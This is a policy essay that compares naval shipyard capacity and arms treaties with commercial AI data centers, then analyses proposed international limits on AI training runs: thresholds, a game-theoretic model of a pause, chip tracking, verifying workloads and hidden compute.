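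The data exchange between sites must take less than a quarter of a second to keep the delay below 5 percent. Light takes only 24 milliseconds to travel the 4,800 kilometers of fiber that would connect them. Handling the amount of data is harder, because each link would have to carry 6 petabits per second, thirty times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Even so, the fiber and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

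Existing commercial sites rarely have such links, and a company would need permits in many places to lay them. A quick conversion would have to use methods that need less communication, such as DiLoCo, which lets each site train alone for many steps before sharing results. Its developers found that sites could go up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. But the loss grows with the number of sites, and dividing a run among eight sites reduces performance about as much as having a third less compute.

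Google's newer version, Decoupled DiLoCo, also lets sites join, leave or fall behind during a training run. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. The links carried only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centers can provide.

The researchers also simulated a data center that has spare chips at night. They began with four groups of chips and at times raised the number to sixteen. The run finished in 62 percent of the normal time, compared with 80 percent for ordinary training with chips added the same way. In another test, they combined two generations of Google's chips without any clear loss of quality. A cloud company could use these methods to train a model on idle chips without displacing its customers.

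These results show that converting scattered sites is feasible, but they come from fairly small models. Frontier models can have more than a trillion parameters, and larger models require the sites to exchange more data. In the Google paper, the method did relatively better as models grew, but the largest model in the main tests had 9 billion parameters.

Pooling thousands of small computers over the internet is much less promising. The largest models trained from scratch this way used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest training runs of 2025. The compute used by these projects has been growing about 20-fold a year, but Epoch AI does not expect them to reach the frontier this decade, mainly because they are unlikely to gather enough chips.

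### Pooling private compute and the power to requisition it

*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, July 2025) estimates how large a training run the US government could complete by the end of 2027 if it combined the country's private AI compute and spent the same share of national income as it did on the Apollo space program. The estimate is 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

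Berg and Ho projected from past sales that the United States would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s. Running 8-bit operations at 40 percent of their maximum speed, that many chips would complete about 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. They would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought that gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply this power.

The projection of 27 million now looks low. If the world's total passes 50 million by the end of 2026 and the United States keeps its 72 percent share, the country will have the equivalent of more than 35 million, a year earlier than assumed.

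But their estimate also assumed that one project could use nearly all of these chips at once. Berg and Ho point out that a developer cannot easily make a run a thousand times larger in one step, because it first needs experiments and trial runs at intermediate sizes. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train and needed more people than the company had expected. A war over Taiwan could also cut off new chips just when the government wanted them. Their more modest estimate, which is easier to believe, is that pooling alone, with no extra power or spending, would make the largest run four to five times bigger.

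The US government's powers over data centers are less direct than the Admiralty's were over liners in 1914. Its main tool is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and require companies to fill national defense orders before others. The government used the act more than a hundred times during the COVID-19 pandemic. Berg and Ho call it a power to requisition, but the act's provision for seizing property lapsed in the 1950s.

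The act might therefore let the government buy cloud computing ahead of other customers, but the courts may or may not let it displace most of a company's customers. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. Congress could pass a new law for data centers, and the Constitution would require the government to compensate the owners. If the government were not in a hurry, it could rent the chips, as Anthropic did.

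Some of the pooling may happen without government action. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the rest of the industry. Epoch AI calculates that if the two had 20 percent of the world's compute and grew a third faster than the total, they would have 40 percent in two and a half years and about 80 percent in five.

### How data centers compare with shipyards

Converting a commercial data center to AI training is more like arming an existing liner, which took days or weeks, than like building a cruiser, which took years. An armed liner was a poor substitute for a cruiser, but a data center with suitable chips and network links can train a model as well as a site built for training.

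A data center might be converted in a week and then need 29 days for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, or most of a year for 10^27. Breakout time has to include the run and any tests before and after it. For a large run, the total can be several months, about as long as the first British corvette took in 1939–40.

Gun mountings delayed British battleships more often than any other part. The obvious equivalents for AI are advanced chips, their memory and electric power. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the leading chips, and three companies make nearly all of the fast memory they use. Power can take longer to obtain, since American grid operators need more than four and a half years to process a request to connect a site of 200 megawatts or more.

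These shortages limit how fast a country can build new data centers, but they do not delay the conversion of one that is already running, because its chips, memory and power are in place. The British navy had the scarce parts on hand only once, when it had four old turrets in storage for *Vanguard*, and it still had to build the rest of the ship.

Staff who can run large training jobs are the closest equivalent to the turret works in a data center conversion. Few people have managed a training run on 100,000 chips, and a failed run can waste months. Frontier developers already employ such people, so they could convert their inference capacity quickly. A government that took over a cloud company's chips without a developer's help might find it harder to get the staff than the chips.

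In both shipbuilding and computing, conversion takes capacity away from commerce. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site with recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month. Under the earlier assumptions, a training run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy the site for about seven and a half months, so its owner would give up around $1.5 billion in revenue. Customers would also suffer, because compute is already scarce. The price of renting AI chips rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. Epoch AI expects a shortage would make the best models more expensive and push ordinary users toward smaller ones.

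Commercial capacity diverted to training is easier to recover than diverted shipping was. A liner sunk on patrol was lost permanently, and a freighter that a yard did not build in 1942 could not carry cargo in 1943. After a training run, the chips can go back to serving customers the same day, and they can also run the new model. A developer can copy that model to any number of data centers, whereas a navy needed another hull and set of guns for each additional ship.

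Outsiders can estimate the capacity of data centers about as well as naval attachés could measure shipyard slips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite photographs and permits to track 86 sites, which have an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. Observers could often see when a shipyard switched to warships because it had to lay different keels, but a data center looks much the same from above whether it is training a model or serving one.

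The best argument for the comparison is that commercial demand pays for far more capacity than does the activity a government might want to limit. No navy could have afforded Britain's merchant yards in 1914, and no government has paid for 16 million AI chips. In both industries, a country can gain a large reserve of capacity without planning to, and its rivals cannot tell its intentions from the size of the reserve.

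The best argument against the comparison with merchant shipyards is that training is a normal commercial activity. AI companies train frontier models all the time and move chips between training and inference as their needs change, whereas merchant yards did not build battleships in peacetime. Much of this data center capacity is therefore not latent. A closer parallel is a yard like John Brown, which built liners and cruisers side by side, although it needed years to change its mix of ships.

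The two reserves also age differently. British yards lost skilled workers and specialized equipment when orders stopped after 1921, but many of their slips were still usable fifteen years later. Data center owners replace chips and servers every three to six years, and chips from the last two years make up most of the world's computing power. The computing reserve grows as long as commercial demand does. If companies stopped buying chips, the reserve would be badly outdated within a few years, even if every data center stayed open.

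## Limits on AI training while computing capacity keeps growing

No international agreement limits the size of AI training runs. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Limits on training exist only in proposals, mostly from researchers who fear people could lose control of very capable AI.

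Anyone drafting a limit on AI training has to decide what to do about commercial data centers. These could carry out a banned training run, and companies would keep building them while the limit was in force.

### Three ways to treat existing data centers

The simplest agreement would limit training runs but not data centers, with each government promising that nobody in its country would train a model with more than a set number of FLOP. The Washington treaty similarly limited battleships but not shipyards. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a cap on training runs and assumes that no country could switch off another's chips, so governments would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A cap alone does not lengthen breakout time. At the speeds assumed in the previous section, an operator with 100,000 suitable chips could complete a run of 10^24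 FLOP in seven hours.

Governments could also register and monitor large clusters of chips. Owners would keep their chips where they are and go on serving customers, but would have to report what they own and let inspectors check how they use it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes an agreement in which companies would declare every large training run in advance and keep records that are hard to falsify. A joint US-Chinese office would compare the records with chip inventories. The aim would be to give each country warning of the other's progress, and both could continue to develop AI.

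The strictest approach is to gather the chips in declared facilities and shut down any that inspectors cannot check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed version, a full treaty text drafted by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Under the treaty, each country would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into a facility open to inspectors. Large data centers could stay in place under private ownership, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger site and use them remotely.

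The researchers also considered destroying the chips and dismantling the factories that make them. A country that wanted to break out might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because they thought inspectors could keep track of the chips, and because keeping the chips would let people go on using existing AI models in the meantime.

### The proposed thresholds

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for limiting or checking AI development. Four set thresholds: the 2025 draft agreement, *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

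| Proposal | Training runs banned above (FLOP) | Runs licensed or monitored above (FLOP) | Clusters banned above (FLOP per second) | Clusters licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Building the Pause Button* | 10^25 | none given | none given | none given |
| 2025 draft agreement | 10^24 | 10^22 | none given | 16 H100s |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 | 10^17 FLOP per second |
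| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 | 10^18 FLOP per second |

The limits on training compute differ by a factor of a thousand. A limit of 10^27 FLOP is about twice the compute used to train Grok 4, while a limit of 10^24 FLOP is about a five-hundredth of it.

Two of the proposals also limit capacity directly by banning clusters above a certain speed, whatever their owners use them for. If they count 16-bit operations, the limits of 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP per second are about the top speeds of 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. The Colossus 1 data center would exceed both. The naval powers never adopted the equivalent, a limit on the size of shipyards.

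By the middle of 2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the draft agreement's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues point out that the Washington treaty also set limits below what countries already had, so they had to scrap ships. Under the draft agreement, companies could keep running their existing models but could not use more than 10^23 FLOP to train them further. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to give written approval before any training run above 10^22 FLOP.

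The limit of 16 H100s follows from the limits on training. At a realistic but optimistic speed, 16 of these chips would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and about two years for 10^24. Together, the 16 chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own more.

### How better algorithms erode a ceiling

A ceiling on FLOP limits the computation in a training run, but the resulting model also depends on data and methods. Finke therefore expects AI to keep improving even under a ceiling below the size of today's typical runs.

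Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls to a third each year. If that continued for five years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today, which is about half the computation used to train Grok 4. To hold capability constant, governments would have to lower the ceiling from 10^24 FLOP to about 10^23 after two years and 10^22 after a little more than four. The limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall just as fast, from 16 H100s to fewer than two after two years and less than one after three.

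Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven on its own.

Warship designers also improved their ships within the treaty limits, but much more slowly. Welding made hulls lighter, for example, but yards could save that weight only once.

### Gan's model of a pause

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, November 2026) models how growing computing capacity would affect an agreement to pause frontier AI. The model has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Both agree to stop making their AI models more capable and to continue only safety research. Their computing capacity still doubles every six months because companies keep installing chips.

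The follower may cheat by resuming development in secret. Gan calculates how long it would then need to reach the level at which the leader stopped. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, or learning from what the leader has already done. At first, diffusion supplies 81 percent of its progress. But diffusion slows as the gap closes, because there is less left to learn, so the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap.

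If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed, the rule would be:

catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *d*

Here *d* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. If *d* is 13.2 percent and *u* is 3.9, the follower catches up in 12 months. In the full model, research speeds up as computing capacity grows and models improve, and Gan sets *d* at 10.6 percent.

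During the pause, neither country's models improve, so the gap between them stays constant. But a follower that starts cheating later has more chips. After 24 months it has 16 times as much computing capacity. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so the follower's own research runs four times as fast. Its catch-up time falls by only about half, to 5.74 months, because diffusion does not speed up with more chips.

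The response window is the time the leader has to discover the cheating and resume its own work before the follower overtakes it. It equals the catch-up time minus any delay in restarting. In the main example, the leader restarts at once, so the response window equals the catch-up time.

### Why the agreement fails at month 18.9

Gan then asks whether the two countries would still want the agreement. Each outcome has a value that combines the risk of catastrophe, the benefits of being ahead and the cost of development:

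- 2.5 for each country if both keep the agreement;
- 3.2 for a country that cheats and gets away with it;
- 1.0 for each country if both race;
- 0.6 for a country that waits while the other advances.

If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other country restarts and both are back in a race worth 1.0. A 32 percent chance of getting caught is then enough to remove the average gain from cheating, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5, the value of complying.

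Inspectors need that 32 percent chance of catching a cheating country within the response window. Gan measures monitoring by the average number of times a month it would catch such a country. If the window is 12 months, 0.0319 discoveries a month, or about one every 31 months, is enough. A shorter window requires more frequent inspections or better equipment, which each country has to pay for. Gan sets the cost at 27 units of value for each monthly discovery.

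| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (discoveries a month) | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

Before counting the burden of monitoring, cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing. Each would therefore accept monitoring at a rate of at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556, discoveries a month. That rate deters cheating only if the response window is at least 6.89 months. The window falls below this at month 18.9, and from then on both countries would rather race than accept enough monitoring to deter cheating.

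### What would change the date

The table gives the last month in which cooperation works in Gan's model. Cheaper monitoring would make the agreement last much longer, and a slow response would shorten it.

| Cost of monitoring | Leader restarts at once | Restart takes one month | Restart takes two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| As in the main example | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
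| Double | never | never | never |

The 31.8-month figure is a limit of the model. The pause in the example lasts 36 months, and by then the follower could not catch up before the pause's scheduled end.

Whether rivals can reach an agreement also depends on their relative strength. A follower six months behind but with as much computing capacity as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. These two countries could never reach an agreement at the normal cost of monitoring, but they could at half that cost. In the main example, the pause would last until month 25.5 if the countries also agreed to do the same safety research and let inspectors check it.

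Gan presents this scenario as an illustration and warns that its dates do not estimate how long a treaty would last. Several inputs, including the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time, come from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The values assigned to survival and control are not based on evidence. The scenario also assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months, which means it quadruples each year, whereas the world's stock of AI chips seems to be growing about 2.5-fold a year. Slower growth would move the date later.

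The model also assumes that the follower gains a decisive advantage as soon as it overtakes the stopped leader. But in Gan's scenario, a leader that waited the full 36 months and then restarted would still be the first to build AI better than the top human experts in every field. If the decisive advantage came only from building such AI first, the follower would have little reason to cheat.

The standard for monitoring is lenient, however. A country that cheated anyway would succeed about 68 percent of the time. Even with the most monitoring both countries would pay for, inspectors would catch cheating that began on the first day only about half the time. A government that feared a single successful breakout would want a much better chance of catching it, but in this model the other country would not pay for the extra monitoring.

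The general result is more reliable than the date. As long as computing capacity grows and models do not improve, a country that starts cheating later needs less time to catch up. This is a serious problem for long pauses such as the one in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, under which the United States and China would pause in 2035 and resume in 2040, with all training in the meantime done in audited clusters.

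### Shrinking yards and growing compute

Computing capacity keeps growing, but the capacity to build battleships shrank during the naval building holiday. British armor mills lost most of their capacity after the Washington treaty, and by 1933 one company made all the heavy turrets. A government would have needed longer to exceed the battleship limits in 1932 than in 1922. Lloyd George had wanted a complete halt in building. He was not trying to weaken the arms firms, but the halt's effect on them probably made the limits safer.

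Only navies bought heavy turrets, so the turret works had nothing to make when navies stopped ordering battleships. AI chips, by contrast, have many buyers. A ban on large training runs would end some of the demand for chips, but customers would still pay to use existing models. Merchant shipyards are a closer comparison, since their size depended on trade and they shrank because trade was poor.

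Weaker shipyards also made it harder for a country to respond if another broke out of naval limits, and Britain was short of shipbuilding capacity after 1936. Similarly, more chips would help the follower cheat on limits on AI training, but they would also help the leader resume training quickly.

Expertise, one part of AI capacity, might decline during a pause. If the limit on training were low, the few people who can manage very large training runs would get no practice, and some would probably move to other work, like the turret designers of the 1920s.

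The two cases also differ in the capacity available when the limits end. British planners in 1921 worried that a rush of orders would fall on plant that had decayed. If computing capacity kept growing at Gan's rate during a three-year pause in AI training, developers would end the pause with 64 times as much as they had at the start.

According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the AI Futures Project warns that pausing AI training while computing capacity keeps growing could lead to a period of very fast progress once the pause ends. The paper finds that a developer with more chips would pass through the later, more dangerous stages sooner. This can lower the total risk even if researchers learn nothing during the pause, provided that the pause begins early enough. But the calculation assumes that danger rises in proportion to the speed of progress. If danger rises faster,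 the rush afterward could make the pause harmful.

Governments could prevent the build-up by limiting chip production. The 2025 draft agreement would let the United States and China cap the number of AI chips made each year at a level that allows for replacing old chips and modest expansion. Scher and colleagues include this option to prevent a rapid breakout. In Gan's model, the response window would stop shrinking if computing capacity stopped growing. A production cap would address the cause of the problem, but it would restrict the whole AI industry, not only the developers of frontier models.

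### Naval remedies and their AI counterparts

| Naval rule | Outcome | Closest rule proposed for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Report each ship before laying the keel | Adopted, with four months' notice from 1936 | Report each run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts |
| Make no parts before a government authorizes the ship | Proposed in 1921 but not adopted | Track each chip from the factory to a declared facility |
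| Do not prepare merchant ships for guns, except by stiffening decks | Adopted in 1922 | Slow the links between groups of chips |
| Scrap surplus battleships | Adopted in 1922 | Switch off chips that inspectors cannot check |

Notice of construction gave rivals useful warning because large warships took years to build. A data center can complete a large training run in days, so notice is useful only if inspectors are already there. Under the draft agreement, countries would also submit a register of their clusters, listing the chips' locations and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

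Finke recommends letting a country leave an AI agreement on four months' notice, compared with the two years required by the Washington treaty. Four months is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data center, so members could respond if a country outside the agreement began building one. But a country that already had a suitable commercial data center could begin training much sooner.

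Chip tracking would serve a similar purpose to the rejected ban on making parts in advance, but companies could still make and stockpile chips, the scarce part, as long as inspectors knew where the chips were.

A proposal to limit the connections between chips closely parallels the rule on merchant ships. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe, for example, groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the rest. Such a group could answer users' requests but could not take part efficiently in a large training run. They think this would require only minor changes to existing technology. Training methods that need less communication would weaken the limit. Google's test of Decoupled DiLoCo, for example, used links of no more than 5 gigabits per second, well below the 25 gigabits per second that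 the draft agreement uses to define connected chips. The draft would therefore also restrict research on such methods.

### Checking what the chips are doing

The naval treaties had no equivalent of workload checks, because battleships were easy to tell from freighters. AI inspectors have to distinguish training from inference on the same machines. One method is to count chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run. The operator declares what the chips did, and inspectors rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. Both sides then calculate whether the unexplained chip-hours are enough for a banned training run.

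In a 30-day month, 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours. A training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 690,000 chip-hours at 40 percent of the chips' top speed. To rule out such a run, inspectors have to account for more than 90 percent of the month's chip-hours, or more than 99 percent at a site with 100,000 chips. Neither site could exceed a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP in a month, though an operator could add up unexplained time over many months or several sites.

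*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check such declarations: security features inside the chips, devices that record the traffic between chips, sensors for power use and similar signs, protection for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. The last three could begin fairly soon, but engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of the equipment for the first three. Scher and Thiergart also expect most technical methods to need years of work, but think that inspectors with physical access to data centers could often make the checks instead.

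### Commercial cost and secrecy

The most obvious objection to strict limits is their cost. If inspectors cannot tell what a chip is doing, the draft agreement requires its owner to switch it off. Large data centers earn so much that even a short shutdown would be expensive. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would impose costs on industry and financial markets, mean giving up useful AI, and end the American lead. They consider this better than a significant chance of human extinction. Readers who think that risk is small will see little reason to accept these losses.

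Better checks would lower the cost because owners could run existing models without interruption. This is a good reason to develop the equipment before governments need it.

The American defense policy institute NIPP (2026) objects that AI is a general-purpose technology in which countries compete for chips, factories and talent, not a weapon that governments can count and cap. It also argues that a slowdown would help China, which is behind. The first point is a good objection to a simple cap on training runs, but a weaker one to the stricter proposals, under which inspectors would count the chips and watch the factories.

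Secrecy may be a harder problem. To check a training run, inspectors might need to know how many chips a site has, how the chips are connected and what they are running. Daley notes that the same information would show how quickly a country could mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Naval attachés once tried to get this kind of information about latent capacity from shipyards.

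Daley compares this with the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. With AI, better analysis of the data would help catch cheating but also reveal more secrets, so countries might respond by allowing less access.

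The usual reply to the worry that inspections would expose secrets is that engineers can design checks that report only whether a site has complied. Daley supports such checks but says it is conjecture whether they would work against a hostile government. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, are more hopeful that verification could make cooperation between the two countries easier. Gan's cost of monitoring leaves out the loss of secrets. If governments considered that loss as great as the cost of the inspections, the cost of monitoring would double, and in the main example they would never reach an agreement.

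### Undeclared sites and the chip factories

A country could also hide a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites with about 10,000 H100 chips, which use 10 megawatts and need large cooling equipment. An image classifier they cite found every data center above that size in its test and missed all the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling units like those of a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-meter shipping container. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if a government tried to conceal it.

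How much a hidden site matters depends on the ceiling set for training compute. At 40 percent of top speed, a site with 10,000 H100s would complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in three days but would need about eight years for 10^27. A site with only 1,000 could complete the smaller run in a month. The lowest ceilings offer the most protection, but enforcing them requires inspectors to find sites that satellites can't identify.

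The best reply is that inspectors can track the chips instead of searching for buildings. TSMC and the three makers of fast memory dominate the supply, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the smallest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could count the chips and follow each one to a declared site. A few naval inspectors could have counted every heavy gun mounting at Krupp or the Vickers turret works in much the same way, but no treaty gave them access. China is developing its own chip industry, so the count would need inspectors there as well.

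Tracking new chips would not reveal the existing ones. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, researchers had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in one count to the companies that owned them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. These probably belong to many owners, so a million is only a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

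Existing chips would be hardest to find at the start of an agreement. Scher and colleagues propose searching sales records, interviewing data center technicians and rewarding whistleblowers. The notes to another version of their draft, on the website If Anyone Builds It, suggest starting with the largest sites. Within 10 days, countries would declare sites with more than 100,000 H100s, and in the next 30 days, those with more than 10,000. But this would give owners of smaller clusters more time to hide them.

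If factory tracking worked, the hidden stock of chips could not grow, and its owners would have trouble replacing any that failed. But better algorithms would make the remaining chips more useful every year, so a country might need fewer of them to build a dangerous model.

### Breakout through research

A country could therefore break out by finding better training methods without adding any chips. Chip registers and factory inspections would not reveal this. The navies had a similar problem with weapon design. American officers measured Japanese shipbuilding slips fairly well but did not learn the true size of *Yamato*'s guns during the war.

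The 2025 draft agreement would restrict research that makes general AI more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as medicine, could continue. Governments would interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors in some organizations. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

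Scher and colleagues call these restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea, but argue that the ceiling on training would soon fail without them. The threefold yearly improvement in algorithms supports this argument. They think the restrictions are enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments have kept some nuclear research secret, but that work usually needed rare materials and large plants, whereas someone can develop a new training method with small experiments and send it abroad in a file.

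AI models can also do some AI research. The draft agreement would let data centers keep running existing models, and Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was not obvious that those models could advance the field much. Models have since taken on a growing share of AI research. Inspectors would now have to check what existing models were working on, as well as whether anyone was training a new one. Scher and colleagues consider it unclear how difficult that would be.
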